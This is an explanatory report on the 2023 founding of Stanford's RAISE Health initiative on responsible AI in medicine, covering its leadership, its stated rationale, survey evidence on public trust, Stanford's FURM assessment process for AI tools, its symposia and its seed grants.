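# The Founding and Launch of Stanford's RAISE Health Initiative in 2023

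## The two founding institutions and the June 2023 announcement

RAISE Health is a Stanford University initiative on artificial intelligence (AI) in medicine. Stanford Medicine and the Stanford Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI) announced it on 14 June 2023. The name stands for Responsible AI for Safe and Equitable Health. Its first leaders were Lloyd Minor, dean of the medical school, and Fei-Fei Li, a computer scientist and then co-director of HAI. Most of the record of its founding comes from Stanford's own publications, which are better evidence of what the university promised than of anything else.

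### Stanford Medicine and HAI

Stanford Medicine is an umbrella name for the university's School of Medicine and two health care systems, Stanford Health Care for adults and Stanford Medicine Children's Health. According to Stanford University's *Stanford Medicine*, Stanford Health Care has more than 2,800 medical staff, and the children's system has more than 65 locations across Northern California. As of October 2026, Stanford University's *Health & Medicine* lists about 485 medical students, 935 master's and doctoral candidates, 1,559 postdoctoral scholars and 1,541 residents and clinical fellows at the school. Hospitals and research laboratories share the university campus, which is true of few American medical centres.

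An organisation like this can help an AI project mainly by providing a place to test tools. Stanford Report's *Inaugural RAISE Health symposium tackles AI's role in medicine* (2024), an article from the university's news service, includes an example from Michael Pfeffer, chief information officer of Stanford Health Care. He described how clinicians at Stanford Hospital tried a program that drafts replies to patients' messages. The drafts were imperfect, but the clinicians who had helped to develop the program said that it lightened their workload. Their involvement means they are not the best judges of it, but a computer science department could not have run the trial on its own. At the same event, Minor made the broader claim that the school and its two health systems, tied to the rest of the university, were "ideally suited" to pioneer responsible AI in everything from basic biology to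 the running of hospitals. Minor was assessing his own institution as its dean, though its work does cover that range.

HAI is younger and does not treat patients. Li founded the university-wide institute in 2019 with former Stanford provost John Etchemendy and computer scientists Christopher Manning and James Landay. Adams reported in *Stanford University launches the Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* that, at the launch, 200 faculty members from all seven of Stanford's schools were taking part and HAI had already supported about 55 research teams. One of those teams was working on intensive care delivery, so medicine was among the institute's interests from the start. Its stated mission is to advance AI research, education, policy and practice "to improve the human condition".

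The institute has grown since. Stanford Report's *Stanford merges AI and data science efforts under single institute* (2026) reports a network of more than 400 scholars and $60 million in grants. HAI also runs a "boot camp" on AI for the US Congress and produces the annual AI Index. It could bring computer scientists, scholars of law and the humanities, and access to policymakers in Washington to a joint initiative with doctors. It also had close ties to industry, and its first advisory council, led by the investor Reid Hoffman, included executives from Google, Microsoft and Alphabet. Such ties are useful to anyone who wants to influence how companies build AI, but they also give outsiders a fair reason to ask how independent the institute's advice on standards can be.

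The two institutions had ties from the start. Russ Altman, a professor of medicine and genetics, was one of HAI's first associate directors, and the radiologist Curtis Langlotz later became another. Neither institution had abundant computing power. Sylvia Plevritis, who chairs Stanford's department of biomedical data science, said in late 2023 that this kind of work needs computing and data resources that most academic institutions do not have.

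### Responsible AI and large language models

Responsible AI means developing and using AI with attention to safety, fairness, privacy, transparency and accountability. Stanford used the phrase in the title of its announcement but did not define it there. Speakers at the 2024 symposium were more specific. One panel described transparency as being explicit about where an algorithm's training data came from, what its makers first intended it for, and whether it will keep learning from future patients' data.

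Fairness largely concerns algorithmic bias, which is systematic error in a system's output that disadvantages some groups. This bias often comes from the training data. At the symposium, Stanford paediatrician Natalie Pageler gave the example of cancer data collections, which often leave out pregnant people. A model trained on such a collection has the same gap before anyone uses it. There is no agreed list of what responsibility requires. *What Responsible Healthcare AI Requires*, from the University of California's television service, UCTV, names access, fairness, transparency, trustworthiness and performance, a list that partly matches the definition above.

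A large language model is an AI system trained on large amounts of text to produce and interpret language. According to *Performance of ChatGPT on USMLE* (Kung, Cheatham and colleagues, 2023), the model learns to estimate how likely a sequence of words is, given the words before it. With enough training text, it can generate plausible sentences that appeared nowhere in that text. This procedure is not specific to medicine, and OpenAI did not develop ChatGPT, its chatbot built on such a model, to give medical advice.

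OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and it reached 100 million users within 64 days. Medical researchers were testing it before the end of the year. Kung and colleagues gave it about 350 sample questions from the three-part United States Medical Licensing Examination, leaving out those that relied on images. The pass mark is roughly 60%. On open-ended versions of the questions, ChatGPT scored 75.0%, 61.5% and 68.8% on the three parts, excluding answers that the graders could not classify as right or wrong. With those answers included, the scores fall to 45.4%, 54.1% and 61.5%. The paper's summary, "at or near the passing threshold", understates the first set of scores and overstates the second. Either set was surprising for a system with no medical training.

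The study most likely to interest patients came out in April 2023, seven weeks before the Stanford announcement. In *Comparing Physician and Artificial Intelligence Chatbot Responses to Patient Questions*, Ayers, Poliak and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT answer 195 questions from a public Reddit forum, each of which a verified physician had already answered. Health professionals then compared the two answers without knowing which was which, and preferred the chatbot's in 78.6% of 585 evaluations. They rated 45.1% of its answers empathetic or very empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the physicians'.

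The comparison somewhat favors ChatGPT. The physicians were volunteers whose answers averaged 52 words, while ChatGPT's averaged 211, and the evaluators had co-written the paper. Ayers and colleagues could not use questions from a health system's own patients because ChatGPT did not then comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law. They also noted media reports that physicians were already using chatbots in their practices without evidence to support it.

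Minor described a similar experience at the 2024 symposium. He had asked a generative AI tool about superior canal dehiscence syndrome, an inner ear disorder that was the subject of one of his discoveries. Within seconds, the tool produced a few paragraphs that he judged "by and large, accurate".

Those results came from models that are now long out of date. Armitage (2025) reported in *Stanford Health AI week convenes experts in AI, biomedicine, education, pediatrics* that, by June 2025, Stanford Medicine researchers had found AI outperforming physicians in some diagnostic and reasoning tasks. Patients have also used AI themselves. In Stanford Report's *9 big ideas from Stanford Health AI week* (2026), patient advocate Sue Sheridan described how an emergency physician in 2024 had advised doing nothing about a drooping face. A chatbot suggested Bell's palsy, a sudden facial paralysis, and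 warned that treatment had to begin within 72 hours. A second hospital confirmed the diagnosis in time.

At the same event, Robert Wachter, chair of the department of medicine at the University of California, San Francisco, said that AI gives enough correct answers to be useful but makes too many mistakes to trust fully. *SHP Launches Podcast on Questions Reshaping Health Policy* (Duff-Brown, 2026) summarises Stanford law professor Michelle Mello's view that note-taking and billing tools, rather than clinical AI, led adoption in hospitals.

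### The announcement of 14 June 2023

Stanford published the announcement through three channels. Stanford HAI (2023) posted it on the institute's website, Stanford Medicine posted it on its own site under Conley's byline (Conley, 2023), and Stanford Medicine also issued it through Business Wire, a commercial press release service. The three versions amount to a single source, because their wording is the same except for minor details, such as whether Li's name is followed by "PhD", and the closing descriptions of the two institutions, which appear only in the Stanford Medicine and Business Wire versions. The only contact listed in the Business Wire version is a Stanford Medicine press officer, which suggests that the medical side handled the publicity.

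Stanford said in the release that the initiative would address "critical ethical and safety issues surrounding AI innovation" and help others navigate the field. It gave the speed of AI's advance as the reason for the launch, and promised a platform of resources, a framework of ethical standards and regular meetings of experts. The release spelled the name "RAISE-Health", but Stanford had dropped the hyphen by the following spring.

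By May 2024 the university was describing the initiative's purpose more briefly, as guiding the responsible use of AI across biomedical research, education and patient care. Stanford Medicine still had this statement on the initiative's website in March 2026. In the 2023 wording, ethics and safety are the work itself, and "others" are to benefit from it. The later wording names the three things that any academic medical centre does and covers ethics and safety only with the word "responsible". Stanford could fulfil it without much effect on anyone outside Stanford. The difference may not mean much, since the change may be only tidy editing and the website kept the platform, the framework and the meetings.

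The initiative's name is similar to that of RAISE (Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare), a separate Harvard-linked conference. The conference first met in Maine on 29–31 October 2023, according to Harvard Medical School's *Responsible AI for Social and Ethical Healthcare*, and met there again in September 2025, according to the HMS Center for Bioethics.

### Who led it

Stanford described the initiative at the launch as "co-led" by Minor and Li. Minor, a physician and inner-ear researcher, is both dean and the university's vice president for medical affairs. Li is a computer vision researcher who helped create ImageNet, a database of labelled images that many people credit with setting off modern deep learning. Li also works on ambient intelligence, meaning AI that monitors what people do in places such as homes and hospitals and responds to it.

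A few months later the titles were different. In Stanford Medicine's *Cautiously optimistic*, a magazine feature from late 2023, Minor and Li are "executive co-sponsors", and four other professors are "co-leaders":

- Russ Altman, who works in bioengineering, genetics and biomedical data science
- Sanmi Koyejo, a computer scientist who studies how to evaluate AI models, including the trustworthiness of systems like ChatGPT
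- Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist who works on AI for medical imaging
- Sylvia Plevritis, a biomedical data scientist who does cancer research

The magazine introduces all six as the initiative's leaders, so the new titles need not mean that Minor and Li had stepped back. Minor, as dean, and Li, as the institute's co-director, seem to have lent their authority while the four professors handled the substance, though Stanford did not describe that division of work in the release or the magazine. Judging by their titles in the magazine, none of the six was an ethicist or a lawyer, which is a little odd for an initiative about ethics. Stanford Medicine had bioethicists on its faculty, and one of them, Mildred Cho, spoke at the first symposium.

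The titles continued to change. In May 2024 Stanford Report again described Li as leading the initiative with Minor. In June 2025 Armitage called James Landay, the HAI co-founder, "RAISE co-lead" and wrote that Minor co-led the initiative, without mentioning Li. Stanford HAI's *Leadership* page from February 2025 listed Li as on leave from her Stanford professorship and Landay as acting co-director of the institute. Landay was probably standing in for Li, and "RAISE co-lead" may have been a reporter's shorthand for that.

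The group of professors still existed at that point. Stanford Medicine scheduled a session by "RAISE Health faculty leaders" on the year's main advances in AI for the symposium of 2 June 2025. The panel on this subject consisted of Altman, Koyejo, Langlotz and Pageler, the chief medical information officer of the children's health system. Pageler may have replaced Plevritis in the group, or may only have joined that morning's panel. By March 2026 the initiative's website listed Minor and Li as executive sponsors and named no faculty co-leaders.

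Two months later Stanford merged HAI with Stanford Data Science, its other university-wide programme in the area, and kept the HAI name. The merger gave the institute a high-performance computing cluster, Marlowe, and Landay remained its director. Li became co-chair of its advisory council and an adviser on AI to Stanford's president, and the *People of HAI* page listed her as founding director in November 2026. Minor was on stage at the RAISE Health symposium in June 2026, so the medical school's side of the leadership has not changed since the launch. It is unclear whether Li or Landay now leads RAISE Health for HAI, because Stanford did not mention the initiative when it announced the merger.

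## The reasons Stanford gave for creating it

In its June release, Stanford justified RAISE Health by pointing to the speed of AI's advance and public distrust of AI in medicine. In *Defining AI's place in health and medicine*, a dean's letter for Stanford Medicine's magazine, Minor then added the danger of biased data and claimed that Stanford was especially well placed to act.

### The speed of AI's advance

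Li said in the release that AI was "evolving at an incredible pace" and that people's capacity to direct it had to keep up. Minor also called for urgency. In the letter, he described a future he expected, in which a doctor's AI assistant turns the world's medical research into a personal treatment plan within seconds and a researcher designs a new drug molecule at the click of a button. He expected AI to matter about as much as the printing press and the internet.

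Events have borne them out, at least on diagnosis. On 22 October 2026 Microsoft researchers published a study in *Science* of a diagnostic system called MAI-DxO. Earlier medical AI typically made a diagnosis after receiving all of a patient's symptoms, laboratory results and scans at once. MAI-DxO has to gather the information itself, according to The Express Tribune's *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose 'sequentially' like a doctor* (2026). A component called an orchestrator coordinates a simulated panel of clinical experts. The system decides what to ask about the patient's history and what matters in the physical examination, then orders tests, and more if it needs them after considering the results, revising its hypotheses as it goes. This is much closer to a doctor's work than the examination questions that Kung and colleagues gave ChatGPT in 2022. "No patient ever came to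 see me with a nice summary," said Dominic King, who runs Microsoft AI's health unit.

The researchers used 304 very difficult cases from *The New England Journal of Medicine* and a second set of more typical emergency cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), MAI-DxO reached the expected diagnosis in 83% of the difficult cases. Physicians reached it in 36% with textbooks and online references, and in 22% without them. On the emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. A version designed to save money scored 81% on the difficult cases, at less than half the estimated cost of the systems Microsoft compared it with.

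The physicians were generalists working alone. A hospital would normally send cases this strange to specialists or a team, so the gap is probably wider than it would be against a good hospital. The cases were also simulations, so the scores can't show whether any patient would have done better. Microsoft plans to test the system with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, where researchers will compare its assessments with physicians' independent assessments. According to The Express Tribune, they will test its ability to sort patients by urgency in emergency waiting rooms.

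So Li and Minor were right about the pace of change in AI, but its implications are less clear. If AI changes this quickly, any standards Stanford wrote in 2023 would soon be out of date too, which is a better argument for constant testing and revision than for a single framework. The urgency also depends on how fast hospitals adopt the tools, not just on how well the tools score.

### Public distrust

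Stanford wrote in the release that awareness of AI and scepticism about its use in health care had both "skyrocketed in the last 12 months". As evidence, it cited one "recent Pew survey" in which most Americans were uncomfortable with the idea of a provider using AI when caring for them.

The survey was a good one. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation, questioned 11,004 adults on 12–18 December 2022. KION, a Californian broadcaster, reported that Pew recruits its online panel through random sampling of home addresses and weights the answers to match the population. The main result is in the title of Pew Research Center's *60% of Americans Would Be Uncomfortable With Provider Relying on AI* (2023), and 39% said that they would be comfortable. On other questions opinion was more divided, as these figures from Southwick (2023), in *Many Americans leery of AI in healthcare*, show:

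| Subject of the question | Favourable to AI | Unfavourable to AI |
|---|---|---|
| Patients' health outcomes | 38% better | 33% worse |
| Mistakes by health care providers | 40% fewer | 27% disagreed |
| Security of patients' records | 22% better | 37% worse |
| Relationship between patient and provider | 13% better | 57% worse |

A further 27% expected little difference in health outcomes. Three quarters of respondents worried that providers would adopt AI too fast, before understanding the risks, while 23% worried they would adopt it too slowly. Respondents seem to have worried more about losing their doctor's attention than about getting poor treatment.

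Americans also judged particular uses of AI differently from AI in general. Pew Research Center found that 65% of American adults would want AI used in their own skin cancer screening, while 60% were uncomfortable with a provider relying on AI. At least a quarter must therefore have held both views.

Stanford's paraphrase of Pew's question makes the public look more hostile to AI than it was. Pew had asked how people would feel if their provider "relied on" AI to do things like diagnose disease and recommend treatments. Stanford's release changed this to a provider "using AI", and Southwick also wrote "used" in his account of the result. That looser wording also covers a doctor who gets a second opinion on a mole from an image classifier, or a clinic that books appointments with AI. Relying on AI to diagnose suggests that the doctor has handed over the judgement.

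The claim that scepticism had "skyrocketed" is even weaker, because one survey measures opinion at only one time. To show a rise, Stanford needed answers to the same question from at least two dates. Pew's interviews began only 12 days after the release of ChatGPT, too early to capture much of the public's reaction to it, and ended six months before Stanford's announcement. Scepticism may well have risen in those six months, but this survey could not have measured the change.

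In Pew's longer series on AI in daily life, 37% of adults were more concerned than excited in 2021, and 50% were in June 2025 (Faverio and Kikuchi, 2026, *Key findings about how Americans view artificial intelligence*). General wariness rose, but the question was not about medicine, and we can't tell from those two dates how much of the change came in the year before the launch.

The closest evidence of a trend in health care comes from two national polls commissioned by The Ohio State University Wexner Medical Center, one in 2024 and one of 1,007 adults in January 2026. Becker's Physician Leadership's *Comfort with AI in healthcare declines as use rises* reports that the share of people open to AI as part of their care fell from 52% to 42%, and the share who believed it could make health care more efficient fell from 64% to 55%. Ravi Tripathi, an informatics chief at the medical centre,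 attributed the decline to the natural hype cycle of any new technology, according to HealthDay's *Americans may be losing trust for AI in health care* (2026), but that explanation would fit almost any loss of enthusiasm. Both polls came after the launch, so they cannot support the claim in the release, though they do suggest that the worry behind it was sound.

Pew surveyed 3,488 adults about AI in medicine again in June 2026. The results it has published do not repeat the 2022 question about comfort, but are more useful for showing what people want. *Americans want transparency when AI is used in their healthcare* (Yam, Pasquini and Kikuchi, 2026) reported that 72% thought it extremely or very important that a provider tell them about any use of AI in their care. It also reported that 63% wanted more say over such use, while 21% were comfortable with the say they had. Only 16% said that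 a provider had ever used AI in their care, and 46% were not sure. Answers again varied by task, with 81% wanting to know about AI in a diagnosis but only 56% about AI in scheduling.

Many Americans also consult AI about their health themselves. Pew Research Center (2026) found that 51% of adults use chatbots and that half of those users, or about a quarter of all adults, ask them what is causing their symptoms. Among people who use chatbots for health, 46% find the information extremely or very helpful. Many Americans seem willing to ask a chatbot about their symptoms yet want to know when their doctor uses AI, an attitude more mixed than "distrust" suggests. Stanford argued in 2023 that decision-makers had to address safety and ethics first to build public trust. Better-tested tools would help, but they would not by themselves give patients what they told Pew they wanted, which was to be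 informed when AI is used and to have a say in it.

### Biased data and unequal care

In the letter, Minor wrote that there were already "plenty of examples" of AI falling short in biomedical research, "typically because of biased or otherwise faulty data", though he gave none. He called it central to the initiative's mission that AI should not worsen existing health inequalities and should help eliminate them. Stanford's release did not mention bias, and it used the word "equitable" only in the initiative's name.

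One of the best documented cases of racial bias in a health care algorithm dates from 2019. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations*, by Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, examined a commercial algorithm that US health systems used to select patients with complex needs for extra help. The algorithm gave each patient a risk score by predicting the cost of their future care, on the assumption that sicker people cost more. But the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally sick white patients, because Black patients had less access to care. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a white patient to get the same score. Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for help from 17.7% to 46.5%.

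The result would have been unfair even if the cost records were accurate, because the developers had chosen to predict spending when the hospitals wanted to know about illness. Pageler described a different problem, in which pregnant people are missing from cancer data. More complete data would fix that gap, but with more billing records the algorithm would only have learned the same pattern more precisely. The term "biased data" covers both problems, and a standard that required only representative data would not have addressed the one that Obermeyer and colleagues found.

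Minor also argued that such cases were not grounds for keeping AI out of medicine. He wrote that no system would be free of imperfection, but that to say current health care had room for improvement "would be an understatement". It is fair to compare AI with the care people get now, which is already unequal. Pew Research Center found that 51% of people who saw racial or ethnic bias in medicine as a problem thought relying more on AI would improve matters, and Southwick reports that 15% expected it to make them worse. Whether AI does improve matters depends largely on choices patients never see, like the one in the 2019 case.

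Of the four reasons, this one best fits what Stanford proposed to do. A hospital that buys an algorithm may be unable to find out what it was built to predict, and shared standards could require the seller to disclose that.

### Stanford's claim to be well placed

Minor wrote that Stanford was "uniquely positioned to define ethical standards and safeguards for AI in medicine". He cited its long history in computer science and AI, its biomedical faculty, its partners in Silicon Valley and its ability to bring decision makers and experts together. In the release, Stanford HAI also cited collaborations with policymakers and "Silicon Valley innovators", and promised the initiative would be a "trusted repository" for work from Stanford and well beyond.

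The strengths Dean Minor listed are real, but "uniquely" overstates them. Other universities have hospitals and computer scientists, and a hospital in Boston will test Microsoft's system on patients. More importantly, most of these strengths help a university build AI rather than set standards for it. Stanford's Silicon Valley partners raise the same doubt about its independence in setting standards as HAI's corporate advisers do.

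Some of the initiative's leaders were more guarded. When Stanford Medicine asked all six in late 2023 what gave them hope and what deserved more attention, Li described a "huge asymmetry" between public and private investment in AI and called it unhealthy for the country. She wanted trusted organisations to assess the technology, as the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the US medicines regulator, does for medicine. Plevritis said that universities needed high-performing AI at lower cost so that the field would have a scholarly perspective as well as a commercial one. Altman hoped for models that needed less electricity and data, so that "large, rich tech companies" would no longer dominate. The release mentioned none of this. Three of the six thought that too much of AI was in private hands, which is a better argument for a university initiative than anything Stanford said about Silicon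 Valley.

They differed on the remedy. Minor looked to government, predicting that the "wow" phase would soon give way to a need for consistent policies on how people develop, use and evaluate AI over the long term. Koyejo focused on evaluation. His group had introduced a framework for testing the trustworthiness of models like ChatGPT, and had shown that some claims of surprising, human-like abilities emerging in language models did not hold up. In 2023 that was a useful caution against the more extreme versions of the speed argument, though medical AI has since become much more capable. Koyejo also wanted the people affected by a system to help design it, which is closer than anything else in the six statements to what patients later told Pew.

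Altman was the most openly enthusiastic. He accepted the concerns about privacy, fairness and justice as reasonable, then turned to the "huge upside" of models that explain a diagnosis to a patient in plain English and AI that acts as a research colleague, forming and testing hypotheses. Plevritis gave an example from cancer research, where AI could combine clinical and molecular data to predict the next event in a patient's care, identified by its "CPT code", which American providers use in billing. Such a prediction could be very useful, but it predicts the care a patient is likely to receive, which is not always the care the patient needs. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied went wrong because of this difference.

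Langlotz repeated the warning that AI systems absorb the biases in their data, and he wanted more attention to fair, practical and sustainable ways of using AI. He also said that clinicians may not have time to act on an AI system's output.

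## What RAISE Health said it would do, and what followed

### Activities and goals

In the June 2023 release, Stanford HAI listed the goals of the platform, the ethical framework and the regular meetings of experts. The initiative was to improve the results of clinical care, speed up research on the biggest problems in medicine, and teach patients, care providers and researchers to deal with advances in AI.

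Stanford did not explain which activity would serve which goal, but the links are easy to guess. Shared data and models would help researchers, best practices would help hospitals, and standards would mainly protect patients by keeping bad tools out of their care. Meetings could serve any of the goals, but only if someone acts on what they hear. Stanford could therefore complete every activity without reaching any of the goals. It is also much easier to document a well-attended symposium than to show that it helped patients.

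The release included no budget, staff numbers, deadlines or measures of success. Stanford also did not claim any power to enforce the standards, even in its own hospitals. This is normal for a university announcement, but it means we can check only which of the promised things exist, not whether RAISE Health is late or over budget.

### The platform

Stanford said the platform would host standards, tools, models, data, research and best practices. By March 2026, Stanford Medicine's home page for the initiative offered a highlights video from the 2025 symposium, a summary report on the first symposium and a newsletter sign-up form. Other pages covered news, past newsletters and grants. None of these pages had a dataset, model or tool to download. In November 2025, the newest item on RAISE Health's *In The News* page was a newsletter from May 2024.

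The newsletter began on 4 April 2024 and came out monthly for a year. In March 2026, RAISE Health still invited readers of its home page to register for a monthly newsletter, but its archive ended with the twelfth issue, from March 2025. Later issues may have gone only to subscribers. The archived issues cover subjects such as a dataset for diabetes research, the difficulty of adjusting for race in clinical algorithms, and "red teaming", the practice of attacking a system to find its faults. They are useful for educating people about AI, but are more like a reading guide than a repository.

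Stanford researchers have released the kind of materials RAISE Health promised, but on other websites. HEAL-AI, a Stanford lab that reviews the ethics of AI tools, offers interview guides, templates and sample reports in *Our Process* for anyone who wants to run similar reviews. These materials are hard to find on the RAISE Health pages.

### The framework

A search found no published RAISE Health standard. In March 2026, almost three years after the launch, the home page still described the initiative as "defining" its framework. In a call for grant proposals, RAISE Health (2024) had instead described the task as sharing "frameworks for ethical AI development and use", which is easier because others could have developed the frameworks.

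Other groups published sooner. According to Harvard Medical School, the similarly named Harvard conference produced a framework document in February 2024, less than four months after its first meeting. The Coalition for Health AI released a draft for public comment that June (CHAI, 2024).

The closest thing to a RAISE Health standard is the set of definitions it used to choose grants. The 2024 grant call defines responsible AI as AI that is transparent, fair and accountable, protects privacy and data, reduces bias, and supports clinicians' decisions to benefit the patient. Safe AI is reliable and accurate under the broad range of conditions in which people will use it. Equitable AI respects human rights, benefits all communities, and provides high-quality care to groups under-represented in biomedical research.

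Stanford used a shorter version when it announced the winners in March 2025. *RAISE Health inaugural seed grant recipients announced* (Armitage, 2025) defined a "safe" system as one that people could trust and that performed consistently. This version omitted accuracy, so a system that was consistently wrong could meet half of the definition. It also omitted the sentence about under-represented groups. These cuts were probably just for length, but similar cuts to a working standard would change which products pass.

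Even the longer definitions are too vague to test a product against. They set no thresholds, require no tests and name no one to do the testing. They also give no guidance for cases where two aims conflict, as when checking a system for bias requires sensitive data about patients' race. The developers of the 2019 algorithm that ranked patients by predicted cost could have called it fair because it scored everyone by the same measure, while its critics could have called it unfair because equally sick patients got different scores. The definition doesn't specify which comparison determines fairness. It is still adequate for reviewers choosing among research proposals, since they are judging what a project is for, but not for a hospital deciding whether to buy the algorithm.

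### How Stanford tests AI tools

Stanford has a detailed procedure for judging AI, the FURM (fair, useful and reliable models) assessment, but it did not come from RAISE Health. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) credits it to the data science team at Stanford Health Care and mentions RAISE Health only as background, as an effort still "establishing" a framework. On Stanford Medicine's *Innovation* page, the technology office attributes FURM to Nigam Shah, the chief data scientist, and describes RAISE Health separately.

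An assessment begins when a doctor, researcher or company proposes a use of AI. After an intake interview, the first stage deals with whether the idea is worth pursuing:

- The team defines the problem, draws a diagram of every point at which the model's output would lead to an action, and looks for alternatives to the model.
- A program called APLUS simulates the workflow, taking into account how many patients the staff can handle. If a model correctly flags 50 patients a week and the clinic can see ten, only ten can benefit.
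- Analysts estimate what the tool would cost or save compared with current practice.
- Ethicists interview developers, clinicians and patients about responsibility, equity, traceability, reliability, governance, avoidance of harm, and patients' autonomy.

In the second stage, the team plans how to put the model into use, including how to test it on the hospital's own data, what computing it needs, and who will be responsible for the budget and staff training.

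In the third stage, the team plans how to measure the effects. It starts with a "silent" deployment, running the model on current patients without showing staff the output, to check whether the model performs as it did on past data. In the "loud" deployment that follows, staff act on the output and the team measures what happens to patients, sometimes with a randomised comparison. The team also plans how often to check the model afterwards and when to update or retire it.

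Callahan and colleagues reported on the first six proposals to complete the first stage:

| Proposed use of AI | Patients a year | Financial projection | Moved to implementation by March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Screening for peripheral arterial disease | about 1,400 | sustainable | yes |
| Measuring calcium in heart arteries on CT scans | about 5,800 | sustainable | no |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | about 700 | needs outside support | no |
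| Screening for a severe type of heart attack in the emergency department | about 150 | needs outside support | no |
| Improving documentation and billing codes for inpatients | about 35,000 | sustainable | yes |
| Identifying sepsis acquired in hospital | about 2,700 | needs outside support | no |

Patient numbers and cost mattered a lot. The heart attack tool failed because it would affect too few patients to justify its cost, and the cancer tool because it required full-time nurses for a small group. Those reasons are defensible, since a hospital has other uses for the nurses. But "useful" in FURM partly means useful to the hospital. The documentation tool went ahead even though the ethics team had warned that it could increase billing and so raise patients' out-of-pocket costs.

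The process is also slow. In early 2024 the team could complete one stage of one assessment a month. At that rate, it could assess about four tools a year if each needed all three stages, in line with its own goal of bringing three to five projects into use. For the program that drafts replies to patients' messages, the team did only the ethical part because it considered estimates of usefulness and cost unnecessary.

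*An Acceptance Criteria Framework for Determining the Implementation Fit*, a proposal for judging language models in public health, criticises FURM for having no specific performance test that a model must pass. The second stage includes testing, but without standardised criteria. Two hospitals could follow the procedure, get the same results for the same model and reach opposite decisions. Some disagreement is reasonable, because their patients and staff differ, but it limits how far FURM could serve as a common standard.

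It is still in use. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Christopher Sharp, the health system's chief medical information officer, described it as part of how Stanford decides what to adopt. He called RAISE Health a way to bring the best minds together to ask hard questions.

### The meetings, and the cost of testing

Stanford has kept its promise of regular meetings better than its other two promises. The first RAISE Health symposium, a half-day event on 14 May 2024, had nearly 4,000 attendees, according to Stanford Report. It fell during what the newsletter called an unofficial AI health week, with four separate events on campus. The week became official the next year, when RAISE Health presented six events on 2–6 June 2025, with thousands of participants (Armitage, 2025, *Stanford Health AI week convenes experts*). There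 were eight events in 2026.

RAISE Health's symposium was one of several events held during the week each year. The others in 2025 were two symposia from Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging (one of them on children), a symposium on medical education, a leadership summit of the Coalition for Health AI and a closed policy workshop at HAI. Stanford Report's list for 2026 omits the summit and the workshop, and adds symposia on mental health, the life sciences and the translation of research into care, plus a meeting between academics and industry. The week had moved away from the people who write rules, though HAI continued its policy work separately.

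Some speakers criticized the field. At the 2025 symposium, Koyejo said that only 5% of studies of health care AI used real patient data, and that 95% of evaluations looked at accuracy while 16% looked at bias or fairness. Andrea Downing, who runs a patient advocacy group, called much of patient consultation "very performative" and asked for seats on governing boards rather than in focus groups.

In a 2024 talk, Shah said that doing the science properly for one model takes about ten years. He said it would cost $138 billion for each of 123 residency and fellowship programmes, which train doctors in their specialties, to test and deploy one model that rigorously at every Stanford site. That is about $1.1 billion per model. Stanford's report of the talk gives no breakdown, so the figure is best treated as a rough estimate. It covers far more than installation, since Callahan and colleagues,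 including Shah, put the cost of integrating one model into a workflow at over $200,000.

Shah concluded that medicine had to find a way to do good science at scale, through partnerships between people who know how to be rigorous and people who know how to expand. Shared standards would be one way. If ten health systems agreed on how to test a model and accepted one another's results, each could in principle pay a tenth of the bill, or about $110 million. That is still far too much for one model, so the tests would also have to become much cheaper. A standard that required every hospital to do ten years of science would make Shah's problem worse.

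Hospitals also cannot share all of the work. At the same symposium, Jesse Ehrenfeld, then president of the American Medical Association, said that the adoption of a digital tool depends on whether it works, whether it works "in my institution", who pays and who is liable. One good study could answer the first question for everyone, but the second needs local data. FURM includes simulations because the same model can be worth a lot in one clinic and nothing in another. The most useful shared standard would therefore specify which evidence hospitals can accept from elsewhere and which they have to collect themselves. RAISE Health has the contacts to work on such a standard but has not published anything of the kind.

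### Grants for research and education

In August 2024 RAISE Health added a grant programme that Stanford had not mentioned at the launch. The programme ties the initiative's work to its goals more directly than anything else, because applicants had to show that their project would improve care, speed up research or educate people about AI. They also had to pass a review of the project's effects on society and report on their results after 12 months. In March 2025 Stanford announced five grants of up to $100,000 each, which together come to less than 0.05% of what Shah thought it would cost to test one model properly.

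The projects, as described by RAISE Health, are varied:

- Sneha Jain, a cardiologist, is testing a tool that finds calcium in the heart's arteries on chest scans that patients had for other reasons. The FDA has already cleared it. The plan is to try it on people being screened for lung cancer, study the legal and ethical issues, and set up a clinic programme to treat those at high risk.
- Tina Hernandez-Boussard and Lu Tian are developing a new index of how a patient's several illnesses combine to affect treatment. The most common one dates from 1987 and leaves out mental health and social conditions.
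- Jeff Hancock, who studies communication, planned to interview 120 Black, Latino and Asian American people about trust in medical AI, then test a questionnaire on groups of 1,300 Spanish and Mandarin speakers.
- Shah, Koyejo and the paediatrician Keith Morse are building CuraBench, a system that generates realistic but artificial patient cases, so that hospitals can test AI on the kinds of patients they treat.
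- Curtis Langlotz leads the design of IMPACT, an AI curriculum for everyone from new medical students to practising clinicians.

Jain's project seems to take up the calcium proposal in the FURM table, which was financially sound but left open who would be responsible for acting on the scores. If so, the $100,000 grant is sensible because it funds work on the problem that Stanford's own review found.

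The grant year should have ended by early 2026, but the grants page has no results from any of the five grants. A search of one large preprint server found no paper on CuraBench. Research often takes more than a year to be published, and the annual reports may be private.

*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) is the closest published work and bears on the same problem. Jonathan Chen, one of its senior authors, is a co-investigator on the IMPACT curriculum and lists the RAISE Health grant among several sources of his funding. A different Stanford grant funded the study, so it is not a result of the programme.

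Wu and colleagues built 100 cases from real requests for advice that primary care doctors had sent to specialists at Stanford. Three physicians rated each possible action in a case from 1 to 9. Leaving out an action rated 7 or more counted as an error, as did recommending one rated 3 or less. An error counted as severe only if all three physicians had rated it severe. These rules give two people a way to check the same system and get the same answer, which the RAISE Health definition of "safe" does not.

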